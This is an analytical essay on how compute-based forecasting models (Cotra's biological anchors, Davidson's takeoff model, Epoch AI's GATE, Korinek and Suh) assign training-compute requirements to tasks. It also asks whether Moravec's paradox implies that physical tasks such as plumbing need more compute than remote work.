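# Moravec's paradox and the compute requirement for physical tasks in models of AI automation

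## How training compute is used to date automation

To estimate when artificial intelligence will be able to do all human work, forecasters often use a measurable quantity, the amount of computation developers use to train an AI system. They first estimate a task's training requirement, which is the computation needed to train a system to do the task as well as a human worker. Then they project the growth of the largest training runs to find the year in which those runs will pass the requirement. The most demanding task in the model sets the full-automation requirement, T, so full automation is dated to the year in which the largest run passes T.

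Suppose a model of this kind puts T at 10³⁶ operations and the date at 2040. Whether that covers fixing a pipe depends on which parts of the job the model counts. A plumber could do some of the diagnosis over a video call, but the rest of the job means lying under a sink, feeling whether a thread has caught, and turning a wrench in a space too tight to see into. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models only "cognitive tasks", defined as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. It gives the example of a plumber, whose visual processing counts. Read literally, the definition also includes the brain's control of the plumber's hands and excludes only the hands themselves. But a figure like 10³⁶ doesn't show whether the person who estimated it took that control into account.

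### Operations, training and running

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a language model uses an enormous number of them to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next word of a text. OpenAI's GPT-1 took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train in 2018. Its GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ in 2026, according to Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, a New York Times article in Italian translation. This is an increase by a factor of about 50 million, or 7.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs), where each OOM is a factor of ten. Forecasters prefer to count in OOMs, which suit quantities that grow by a steady percentage because such quantities gain the same number of OOMs every year.

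Running a trained system takes computation each time the system works, and this runtime compute is separate from the compute used in training. Davidson therefore distinguishes AI that could readily perform a task from AI that could readily automate it. A training requirement covers only the ability to perform the task, while automating it also takes enough chips to run as many copies as there are workers to replace.

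### Effective compute

Raw FLOP are a poor guide to progress over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance out of fewer of them. Effective compute is a correction for this. It is the physical computation used in training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a stated base year. Physical computation is in turn money multiplied by what the money buys, so there are three factors:

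effective compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

A laboratory that spends $100 million on a training run at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar performs 10²⁶ FLOP. If its algorithms need a tenth of the computation that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, the run is equivalent to 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Because spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency multiply together, a forecaster can project each one separately and add their growth in orders of magnitude.

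The base year fixes the unit, as the year does in "constant 2020 dollars". The run in the example is 10²⁷ in 2020 units but 10²⁶ in units of its own year. Comparing a requirement in 2020 units with a training run in its own year's units therefore gives an error of a factor of 10, and the error grows every year that algorithms improve.

This conversion is less stable than an inflation index. An earlier estimate put the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the key innovations of those years in small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of 10. Much of the remainder turned out to depend on the size of the training run. In one of their comparisons, described in the newsletter of the research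 institute Epoch AI, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds at larger scales, a 2026 FLOP has no single value in 2020 FLOP. That is uncertain, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, nine orders of magnitude short of the largest runs.

The Epoch AI essay also suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Better-filtered web text reduces the compute needed to train a language model, but it probably wouldn't do the same for a system learning to grip a pipe fitting, unless that system is built on the language model. Applying a single efficiency multiplier to all tasks ignores this possible difference.

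### The biological anchors

Unlike the growth of training runs, T cannot be observed. The best-known attempt to estimate something like it is *Draft report on AI timelines*, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), circulated in 2020. Cotra warned that the numbers were still changing. The forecast is now mostly of historical interest, but later models adopted the report's method of setting a compute requirement.

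Nobody had trained a machine with general human abilities, so Cotra took the one available example, the human brain, and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Training could mean what a single brain computes between birth and age 32, or everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. Cotra estimated the second quantity by assuming that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.

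Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates between these extremes. They assumed that the machine would perform about as many FLOP as the brain for each second's worth of human experience, and would have as many parameters as neural networks of that computing power typically have. Cotra then used known regularities in machine learning to estimate how many training examples a network of that size would need. The estimates also depended on the length of one example, or the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. Reading a sentence is enough for a true-or-false question about it, but judging skill at running a long project might take months. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, about 32 years, and named the horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty in the report. The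 table gives the medians and weights as Epoch AI summarised them in a 2022 guide.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain, birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
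| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples of 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is far too low. She then combined this distribution with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and estimated roughly even odds of transformative AI by 2050.

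The even odds were for a "transformative model", a single trained system whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could plausibly meet that standard through research, engineering and management alone, without doing physical work such as plumbing. Davidson later used the same distribution of compute requirements for a different target, AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks. He acknowledged the change and argued that the framework could serve for both. Perhaps it can, but he kept the same numbers for a target that covers more tasks, and nobody had derived those numbers from a list of tasks to begin with.

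Cotra's date has held up less well than the method. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, draws on a review by John Crox, who found that effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, where Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which improved about threefold a year rather than the assumed 30% or so. Cotra had started from a faster rate, measured for image classifiers, and deliberately lowered it, partly because a transformative model might need separate advances in "vision and language and motor control". The measurements that have since shown Cotra's rate to be too slow come largely from language models, so they do little to settle the concern about motor control.

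### Where training runs stand now

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year (0.7 OOMs) since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar by 49% a year since 2023, which together imply compute growth of slightly more than fivefold a year. A separate summary of Epoch AI's databases lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. Bhatia's figure for GPT-6 Astra is nearly twice that, so 10²⁷ FLOP is a reasonable round number for the frontier in late 2026.

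There are some signs of a slower pace. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023, and the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra works out to only about half an order of magnitude a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, again by Epoch AI's figures, is growing 2.5-fold a year. Training compute cannot grow at twice the rate of chip supply for very long.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are much less precise. The older standard figure is a threefold gain each year. The Epoch AI essay, from February 2026, gives a guess of tenfold once all stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, but it tracks the least computation with which anyone has matched a given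 level of capability. Progress at the frontier may well be slower, because developers who follow can learn from the outputs of the leading models.

The next table shows how much the assumed rate matters. It converts a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 2026 into 2020 units, assuming a constant rate over all six years, and combines that rate with the fivefold growth in physical compute.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | The 2026 run in 2020 units | Growth in effective compute | Time to gain one OOM |
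| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.0 OOMs a year | 12 months |
| 3× | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.2 OOMs a year | 10 months |
| 10× | 10³³ FLOP | 1.7 OOMs a year | 7 months |

The bottom row is somewhat doubtful. A tenfold gain each year for six years is a factor of a million, and the Epoch AI author who proposed the rate finds a gain that large hard to square with how little the designs of language models changed between 2019 and 2024. Still, the top and bottom rows differ by more than four OOMs for the same physical run. Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them is also four OOMs. The uncertainty about today's frontier, measured in 2020 units, is therefore about as large as the entire gap in his model.

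### Moravec's paradox and the single scale

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers reach an adult's level fairly easily on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Marvin Minsky, Rodney Brooks and other AI researchers made similar observations in the 1980s, and the pattern is now called Moravec's paradox.

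Moravec's paradox is a problem for any model that places all tasks on one scale of difficulty. Such a model needs to rank tasks by how early they will be automated, and the obvious guide is how hard people find the work or how long they train for it. If Moravec was right, that guide is unreliable for physical work. For example, a model that ranked jobs by years of schooling would predict that furniture movers will be automated well before tax lawyers.

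Brain anchors give one figure for the whole brain, which both reasons and controls movement, so they don't show whether remote or physical tasks will be automated first. If a forecaster adopts a T of this kind without mentioning physical work, it can be read in two ways. T may be the requirement of the hardest remote task, one that a person can do entirely through a computer. Physical tasks, which require someone to move, handle or operate things in the world, may then need more compute, in which case plumbing would be automated later than the model's date. Or T may already cover plumbing, and remote work could be finished some time before the model's final date. The physical offset, k, is how many OOMs more training compute the hardest physical task needs than the hardest remote one. Moravec's observation suggests a positive k, but it concerned what engineers of the 1980s could get their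 machines to do, not training FLOP, so k could also be zero or negative.

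## How existing models assign a requirement to each task

Nobody has estimated how much training compute each task in the economy needs, so modelers who forecast when automation will happen treat tasks as ordered from least to most demanding. They guess the training requirement at one or two points in that order and draw a simple curve through them. This curve, called the automation function, gives the share of tasks AI can do for a given effective compute of the largest training run. A task's requirement follows from its place in the order, but the models don't specify which task goes where, so they don't give a requirement for any particular task, such as plumbing.

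The best-known picture of the idea is Moravec's landscape of human abilities, which slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic is already under water, and other abilities are on higher ground. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's 2023 study, the area of the land stands for the economic value of the tasks. The land can have any shape, so moving furniture could well be on very high ground. But there is only one water level, so a rise that comes from better language models counts for every task.

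### Davidson's two points

Davidson's automation function depends on two best guesses about training compute, measured in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A training run of 10³² FLOP would produce AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and a run of 10³⁶ FLOP would produce AI that can do all of them. The model interpolates between these points. If tasks are spread evenly across those four orders of magnitude, each one adds 20 percentage points, and AI can do half of all cognitive tasks at 10^33.5 FLOP.

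The percentages refer to economic value. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of cleaning. He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. He rejected 5% because AI could pass it with a few isolated successes, and he gives automated driving as an example. Driving therefore counts as a cognitive task in this model, and Davidson could imagine AI doing it early, even though a driver perceives and controls movement in real time.

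The figure of 10³⁶ is based on Cotra's median for transformative AI, which the *Takeoff speeds report* gives as 10³⁵. Davidson added one order of magnitude because AI that can do every cognitive task should be harder to train than AI that transforms the economy. The adjustment is easy to miss because he describes the distribution of requirements in his summary as the same as Cotra's. The added order of magnitude has to cover everything a transformative system could do without, including any control of movement that falls under Davidson's definition of a cognitive task.

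Physical work does appear elsewhere in the model. The full report says that AI won't automate physical labour without robotics to give it a body, so it measures AI's output in remote workers. The model also assigns a fixed fraction of tasks to machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson estimates that unlimited AI without additional equipment would raise world output only about sixfold, though he calls this a wild guess. Physical constraints therefore slow the modelled economy through a shortage of equipment, but they don't change the training requirements.

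Davidson gave one class of tasks, research on AI software and hardware, its own requirements. He assumed that this research would be somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so by the time AI can do 20% of general tasks it might do 40% of research tasks. On the evenly spaced line above, this moves the curve for research down by one OOM. In his simulations, allowing for the possibility of such a shift shortened the median time between 20% and 100% automation from about four years to three, because AI would start speeding up its own development sooner. A modeller who thought physical tasks were harder to automate could likewise move the curve for those tasks up by k OOMs.

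### The evidence for a gap of four OOMs

The effective FLOP gap determines how much earlier easy tasks are automated than hard ones, and Davidson says the evidence can only weakly inform estimates of it. His full report lists eight considerations and weights each from 1 to 5.

| Consideration | Implied gap in OOMs | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training requirement for all cognitive tasks | At most 12 | 5 |
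| Limits of the AI systems of 2022 | At most 9 | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 | 2 |
| Differences in compute needs between domains | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement with compute within one domain | About 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and ability across animals | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size and ability among humans | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

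The weighted average of the five rows that have a best guess is about 4.2, using Davidson's weights and counting horizon length as 5. He settled on four and thought anything from one to eight was possible.

The comparison between domains matters most for physical work. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a set of language benchmarks. In his projection, the easiest benchmark passed 90% with four or five orders of magnitude less training compute than the hardest. Davidson cut this gap to three orders of magnitude because newer training methods get more out of each FLOP, then added two back because paid work is much more varied than a set of language tests. The added two are a guess about everything the benchmarks leave out, including physical tasks.

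Davidson also compared AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II and has 139 million parameters, with GPT-1, which has 117 million. AlphaStar took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-1 about 10¹⁹, a difference of four OOMs. AlphaStar learned largely by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and adjusts according to whether it receives a reward. Davidson thought the difference was typical and concluded that the gap would exceed four OOMs if some valuable tasks needed this kind of training. Robots often learn to move by reinforcement learning too, so this comparison may be the closest he comes to an estimate for sensorimotor tasks (the part of physical work that consists of perceiving and controlling movement in real time). It is still not very close, because AlphaStar has no body and could play millions of games against copies of itself.

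Two other reasons Davidson gives for why domains differ are familiar problems in robotics. Some tasks require a system to transfer what it learned in simulation to the real world, and some, such as driving, require far higher reliability than drafting an email. Davidson did not quantify either, but including them means his gap already contains some of the difficulty of physical work, so adding a physical offset to it could count that difficulty twice.

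The estimates from within a single domain use language models and the board game Go. GPT-3's training used about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2's, and Davidson roughly estimated that two more increases of that size would take AI from performing a fifth of language-based tasks to performing all of them. In Go, each doubling of training compute raised AlphaGo's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, by 300 to 700 points. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 points below the world's best player, so one to three OOMs cover that range. Davidson considered both estimates too low for the job market as a whole, which involves a wider range of tasks than any single domain.

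Evidence on brain size suggests a smaller gap. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson estimated that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times as large takes 24 such increases, which add about 110 points. A model ten times as large needs about a hundred times the training compute, because the amount of training data has to grow with it. Two more OOMs of training compute would therefore take AI from an IQ of 45 to 155, which Davidson thought was enough to go from performing under 20% of tasks to nearly all of them.

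His own objection is that AI doesn't have a human profile of abilities. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which nobody with an IQ of 45 can do in their head. An equally good objection in the other direction is that plenty of people who score badly on IQ tests can carry a sofa down a staircase, while Moravec said that IQ tests were fairly easy for computers. If Moravec was right, the IQ calculation measures the distance between the easier and harder parts of remote work and tells us almost nothing about physical tasks.

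Finally, automating only part of a job can be awkward. Davidson imagines 100 elementary tasks, of which each job needs 90, and supposes that partial automation only becomes practical once AI can do 80 of the 90. Most jobs would then go from barely to fully automated over a narrow range of compute. His example assumes that AI masters the elementary tasks in random order. If the physical tasks come last, jobs without them could be automated quickly and jobs with many of them much later, and a single gap would describe neither group well.

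### GATE's straight line

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how investment in AI, automation and economic growth reinforce each other. Its automation function follows Davidson's idea but has an explicit formula in three pieces, with logarithms to base 10:

- f(C) = f₀, when C is at most T / 10^Δ
- f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log T + Δ) / Δ, when C lies between T / 10^Δ and T
- f(C) = 1, when C is greater than T

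Here f(C) is the share of tasks AI can do, C is the effective compute behind the best AI system, and f₀ is the share AI can do at the start. T is the full-automation requirement. Δ is the effective FLOP gap, measured in this formula from the point where the share begins to rise instead of from 20%. The share stays at f₀ until C comes within Δ OOMs of T, then rises by the same amount with every OOM until it reaches 100%.

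By default, T is 10^36.5 FLOP and f₀ is 10%. The model sets Δ to 0.55 times the distance between T and the largest training run at the start of 2025. That run was 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10^25.7, so the distance is 10.8 OOMs and Δ is 5.9. Automation therefore starts to rise 5.9 OOMs below T, at about 10^30.6 FLOP. Going from 10% to 50% covers 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points, which takes 44% of Δ, or 2.6 OOMs, so AI can do half of all tasks at about 10^33.2 FLOP.

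| Share of tasks AI can do | *GATE* defaults (FLOP) | Davidson, tasks evenly spaced (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10^30.6 | not specified |
| 20% | 10^31.2 | 10³² |
| 50% | 10^33.2 | 10^33.5 |
| 90% | 10^35.8 | 10^35.5 |
| 100% | 10^36.5 | 10³⁶ |

The columns have similar values, but the evidence for the newer one is no stronger. The fraction of 0.55 comes from assuming that automation will pick up after about five more OOMs of training compute, which the paper takes to be a decade's growth. The appendix that explains the defaults gives the fraction as 0.55 in one place and 0.52 in another, and it measures the gap from 20% of tasks, whereas the formula starts from f₀. Neither discrepancy moves any threshold by as much as one OOM.

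The initial 10% is based on two estimates of earlier automation, not on a measurement of what AI could do in 2025. One uses the share of world output that went to computing by the 2000s, about 0.1%, which in this model implies that machines had taken over 10% of tasks. The other comes from a study of the US labour market that found a similar change between 1987 and 2017, well before most of today's AI existed.

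In *GATE*, C depends on runtime compute as well as the size of the largest training run, because a trained system can often do better if it computes for longer on each problem. By default, a system may use up to 100,000 times the minimum runtime compute, and every two OOMs of runtime compute replace one OOM of training compute. The maximum bonus is therefore 2.5 OOMs, a factor of about 316. With this bonus, a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP would be enough for full automation, provided someone pays for the extra runtime compute.

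The bonus is the same for all tasks, which is implausible for sensorimotor ones. A program fixing a software bug can try a thousand repairs and keep the one that works, but a robot that is dropping a pane of glass has only one attempt and a fraction of a second to make it. If physical tasks can't use the bonus, they need up to 2.5 OOMs more training compute than remote tasks at the same place in the line. This would amount to a positive k even if the two kinds of task were otherwise equally demanding.

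Each task also has a runtime requirement, which rises by nine OOMs from the easiest task to the hardest. The easiest requires 10¹⁵ FLOP a year, a figure derived from a 1990s program that recognises printed characters, at an assumed 20 characters a second. The hardest requires 10²⁴ FLOP a year, somewhat more than an estimate of what a human brain performs in that time. Character recognition, a perceptual task, is the only actual task that the calibration places on this range, and it is at the very bottom.

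### Where GATE's requirement comes from

*GATE* defines T as the compute needed for AI that can do "essentially all tasks in the economy". That must include roofing and nursing, since the paper mentions manual tasks only to say that it doesn't treat them separately. Yet the value of T comes from Cotra's estimate for transformative AI, and a system could be transformative without being able to do roofing. Davidson made an explicit allowance for the step from transformative AI to all cognitive tasks, but the *GATE* appendix makes none for the longer step to all economic tasks.

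It also doesn't show how 10^36.5 follows from Cotra's distribution, whose median Davidson puts 1.5 orders of magnitude lower. Nothing in the appendix supports reading the difference as an unstated allowance for physical work. The permitted range for T runs from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, the medians of Cotra's genome and evolution anchors. This suggests that Epoch AI wanted to cover Cotra's uncertainty and had no particular task in mind for the upper end.

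*GATE* also seems to mix up its units. Cotra counted FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while *GATE* sets algorithmic efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025. Converting a requirement from 2020 to 2025 units should lower it, but the appendix mentions no conversion, and the default is higher than Cotra's median. The same appendix cites algorithmic progress of 0.4 OOMs a year, or two OOMs in five years. At that rate, T should be 10^34.5, and with the other defaults unchanged, AI could do half of all tasks at 10^31.8.

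Epoch AI describes the model's outputs as conditional on the inputs, not as forecasts, and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. An error of two OOMs may therefore not matter much to anyone who uses the model as intended. But the error matters a good deal for the physical offset, because a k of one or two OOMs would be no larger than the error.

### Whether there is a hardest task

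Davidson and Epoch AI assume that the compute requirements of tasks have an upper limit. Korinek and Suh (2024) examine that assumption in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They break work into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling a theory and noticing from students' faces that they are lost. Each task has a complexity, i, which they prefer to interpret as the compute a machine needs to carry it out. Machines can do every task whose complexity is below an automation index, I, which grows exponentially. The function Φ(i) gives the share of tasks with complexity up to i.

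Complexity in this sense is runtime compute. The paper nevertheless uses a chart of training compute as evidence that the index grows, which conflates the two quantities. The distinction matters because a task could take little compute to perform but a lot to learn, and catching a ball may well be such a task.

The paper contrasts two shapes for Φ:

- With a bounded distribution, some task is the most complex, at I_max. In the simulations Φ(i) = log i / log I_max, which is a straight line on a scale of OOMs, like the climb in *GATE*. Full automation arrives when the index passes I_max.
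- With an unbounded distribution, the share of tasks more complex than i is i^(−λ), where a smaller λ means a thicker tail of hard tasks. Each OOM removes the same fraction of what remains. If an OOM halves the remainder, ten OOMs still leave a thousandth of all tasks, and automation never reaches 100%.

In the unbounded case there is no T, so full automation has no date. In the bounded case, Korinek and Suh choose the bound rather than estimate it, so that full automation takes 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. A further scenario mixes the two distributions. Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail remains, perhaps because law or custom reserves those tasks for people. A reader who thinks robots will lag far behind software could use the same mixed distribution, with physical tasks in the tail.

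The argument for a bound is that the human brain can perform only a finite amount of computation. The same brain controls the body, so the argument should also apply to physical tasks, and it makes an infinite runtime compute requirement for plumbing implausible. But it doesn't usefully limit the training requirement, for which the medians of Cotra's anchors span 13 orders of magnitude.

Korinek and Suh say more about physical work than Davidson or Epoch AI do, but their remarks don't quite agree. Their baseline model covers cognitive tasks, yet they use walking on two legs over uneven ground as their example of a task that is effortless for people but takes machines a lot of computation. In a footnote, they cite Moravec's paradox to argue that computational complexity also holds back the automation of physical tasks. This suggests a positive k, at least for runtime compute. They later say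 they expect advances in robotics to bring non-routine manual jobs under pressure from the same AI models that threaten office work, which suggests a k near zero.

The footnote also says that an extension will treat cognitive and physical tasks separately, but the extensions in the March 2024 version cover other topics, such as fixed resources and jobs that society reserves for people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates the two groups, but it only assumes that physical tasks require far more compute and doesn't estimate how much more.

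### The defaults against 2026

Since Epoch AI chose *GATE*'s defaults, the largest training run has grown from 5 × 10²⁵ to about 10²⁷ FLOP, and algorithms have had nearly two more years to improve. The table below applies the model's function to the frontier of late 2026, including the full 2.5 OOMs for runtime compute. The last column also converts T from 2020 to 2025 units, using each row's rate of algorithmic progress.

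| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | C in late 2026 (2025 units) | Share of tasks, T as published | Share of tasks, T converted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 10^30.1 | 10% | 14% |
| 3× | 10^30.5 | 10% | 29% |
| 10× | 10^31.5 | 24% | 100% |

With a threefold gain, the published default has AI in late 2026 able to do 10% of tasks, the same share as at the start of 2025, and just short of the point where automation starts to rise. With a tenfold gain, a properly converted T gives 100%, which is plainly wrong for remote work and even more so for plumbing. So a tenfold gain, a T of 10^36.5 in 2020 units and the full runtime bonus can't all be right.

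Some evidence from paid work can now be compared with these shares. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a rate of 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

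GPT-6 Astra is the more useful of the two because its training compute has been estimated. If algorithms improve threefold a year, its training run is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, whereas Davidson expected 20% of cognitive tasks to need 10³². If a fifth of freelance projects represents roughly a fifth of remote tasks, he set the requirement for the easier remote tasks about two orders of magnitude too high. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, the run is equivalent to about 10³³ FLOP, and AI is somewhat behind his schedule.

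The speed of the rise supports the same conclusion and depends less on the choice of base year. At the growth rates given earlier, effective compute probably grew by 1.1 to 1.8 OOMs in those thirteen months. The gain of 39 percentage points is then 21 to 36 points per OOM, compared with 15 in *GATE* and 20 on Davidson's evenly spaced line. The compute requirements of remote tasks may therefore be closer together than in either model. But some of the gain must have come from better tools for the agents and more computation per project, so these figures overstate the effect of training.

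The index is a poor substitute for the share of all remote tasks that AI can do. It counts projects, while the models weight tasks by what people earn from them. Freelance projects come with a brief and end in something a client can inspect, but much salaried work has neither, so the score probably overstates how much remote work agents can do in general. On the other hand, an agent that gets nine steps of a project right and fails the tenth scores nothing, although it can evidently do most of the tasks involved. The index also doesn't record each agent's training compute. It contains no physical tasks, so even a score of 100% would be compatible with any value of k.

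If scores on the index keep rising by about 30 points per OOM, they will go from 41.3% to 100% after two more OOMs, at a C of roughly 10^32.4 if algorithms improve threefold a year. Progress will probably slow before then, because the last projects are likely to be the hardest. Even so, the published T is four OOMs higher than that C, and the converted T is nearly two OOMs higher. If T is right for the whole economy, some of the most demanding tasks must lie outside the index, and physical tasks are an obvious candidate. But T may also be too high. Scores on remote projects can't show which explanation is right, since the scores would be the same either way.

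## What counts as a physical task

Any estimate of k depends on which tasks count as physical, and people use the word for at least four kinds of work. The first requires the worker to be there in person, the second requires sharp perception and dexterity, and the third requires a body or a machine that can push and lift. People sometimes include a fourth kind, which machines could do but which customers want, or the law requires, a human to do.

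| Why the work seems physical | Example | What an AI system would lack | Can more training supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | Receptionist | A camera, screen and speaker in the building | No |
| Perception and dexterity | Watch repairer | The skill of perceiving and controlling fine movements | Yes |
| A body or machine | Refuse collector | Something strong enough to lift a bin | No |
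| Preference or law | Judge | Being human | No |

A training requirement measures how much compute it takes to give a system a skill, so it can represent only two of these four, perception and dexterity. A model that put judges at the top of its compute scale to reflect legal barriers would imply that a large enough training run could remove those barriers. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* leaves such barriers out, and notes that regulation can stop firms from automating a task that AI can already do cheaply. *GATE* also omits them, and gives as examples lawyers and judges, whose work is mostly reading, writing and talking.

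Perception doesn't always involve a body. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) mentions drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which was easy for people long before it was easy for computers. A person can do this entirely on a computer, so it is a remote task. The sensorimotor part of a physical task is perception and the control of movement, and the rest is equipment, such as an arm or a lorry.

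### Davidson's plumber

Davidson's "cognitive task" doesn't correspond exactly to either a remote or a physical task, because it covers both what someone could in principle do remotely and what the human brain does. He counts a plumber's "deciding what specific actions to take second by second" as cognitive work, but he also says that disembodied AI won't automate physical labour without robotics.

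The two statements are consistent if physical labour means only what the muscles do. In a footnote that supports this reading, Davidson writes that a plumber's distinctive skills lie mostly in working out what to change and how, and much less in the body's ability to carry out the brain's commands. If cognitive tasks are defined this broadly, AI that can do all of them could also control a plumbing robot, and only the robot itself would be missing.

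Other passages suggest a narrower reading. The same footnote proposes measuring the cognitive share of wages by how much of each job someone could do remotely, and counts the rest as physical labour. By that measure, tightening a pipe fitting is physical labour, even though the brain controls the movement. The phrase "second by second" doesn't settle which reading is right, because a supervisor could tell a plumber every second what to do next but couldn't control the hand movements that turn the wrench.

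Suppose T is 10³⁶ FLOP and k is 2. On the broad reading, T is the requirement for controlling the plumbing robot, and the hardest remote task requires 10³⁴ FLOP. On the narrow reading, T is the requirement for the hardest remote task, and controlling the robot requires 10³⁸ FLOP. The published distribution of requirements is the same on both readings.

Davidson is not quite consistent about how much physical labour matters to the economy. He expects the share of world output paid to cognitive labour to be only slightly lower than the share paid to all labour. But when he estimates the value of automating 20% of cognitive tasks, he says that ignoring non-cognitive labour might make the estimate too high by a factor of two, which would be about right if half of all labour were non-cognitive.

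Davidson's model contains no physical labour, so the problem does not arise. For hardware research, he suggests counting any non-cognitive human work with the tasks of machines and equipment, which AI never takes over in his model. This is a reasonable simplification for a chip laboratory, where such work is a small part of the total. If plumbing were treated the same way, no amount of compute could automate the manual part of a plumber's work.

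Davidson counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task only if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. If a capable plumbing robot cost ten times as much as a plumber, AI could not "readily" do plumbing, however well it controlled the robot. Extending his thresholds to physical tasks would therefore mix the price of robots into a quantity measured in FLOP.

### Erdil's occupations and *GATE*'s digital workers

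Erdil divides occupations by how much physical skill they demand. Teachers and pharmacists generally work in person, but Erdil doesn't think their jobs need complex perception or movement. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons need more dexterity, so Erdil expects AI to automate their jobs later than work such as software engineering. This test is better than asking whether someone could do the job from home, because some jobs that must be done in person need little physical skill.

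This division is less useful for assigning compute requirements because it classifies whole occupations, while training requirements apply to individual tasks. A pharmacist still has to take the right box off a shelf, and a teacher of five-year-olds spends part of the day helping with coats and shoelaces. These demands seem modest because nearly everyone can meet them, but Erdil thinks that how easy a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines.

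*GATE* does not distinguish physical tasks from other tasks, and AI performs all of them through "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the runtime compute that society allocates to it, divided by the runtime compute required for one worker's output. Each digital worker adds as much as one human would. Even a digital roofer consists entirely of computation. The model includes physical capital only as a total for the whole economy, so no particular task needs a robot.

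*GATE* acknowledges that the difference between manual and cognitive work is probably important, since AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world and digital workers may need other inputs there. Epoch AI left the distinction out because it would make the model slower to compute, and because there are no good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or of how robots turn inputs into work. In effect, *GATE* assumes that every digital worker gets a suitable body for free. That assumption is bad for predicting economic growth but quite good for defining a training requirement, because it leaves only the skill to be learned.

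### Cases that divide the definitions

Someone in an office could steer a robot that closes valves in a flooded basement. The operator works remotely, so even the narrow reading of Davidson's definition makes this a cognitive task. With a good enough robot, someone could in principle do almost any physical job this way, including plumbing, so the words "in principle" make the narrow reading equivalent to the broad one. To keep remote and physical tasks separate, "entirely through a computer" has to exclude controlling a robot. Closing the valve is then a physical task, and the operator supplies its sensorimotor part.

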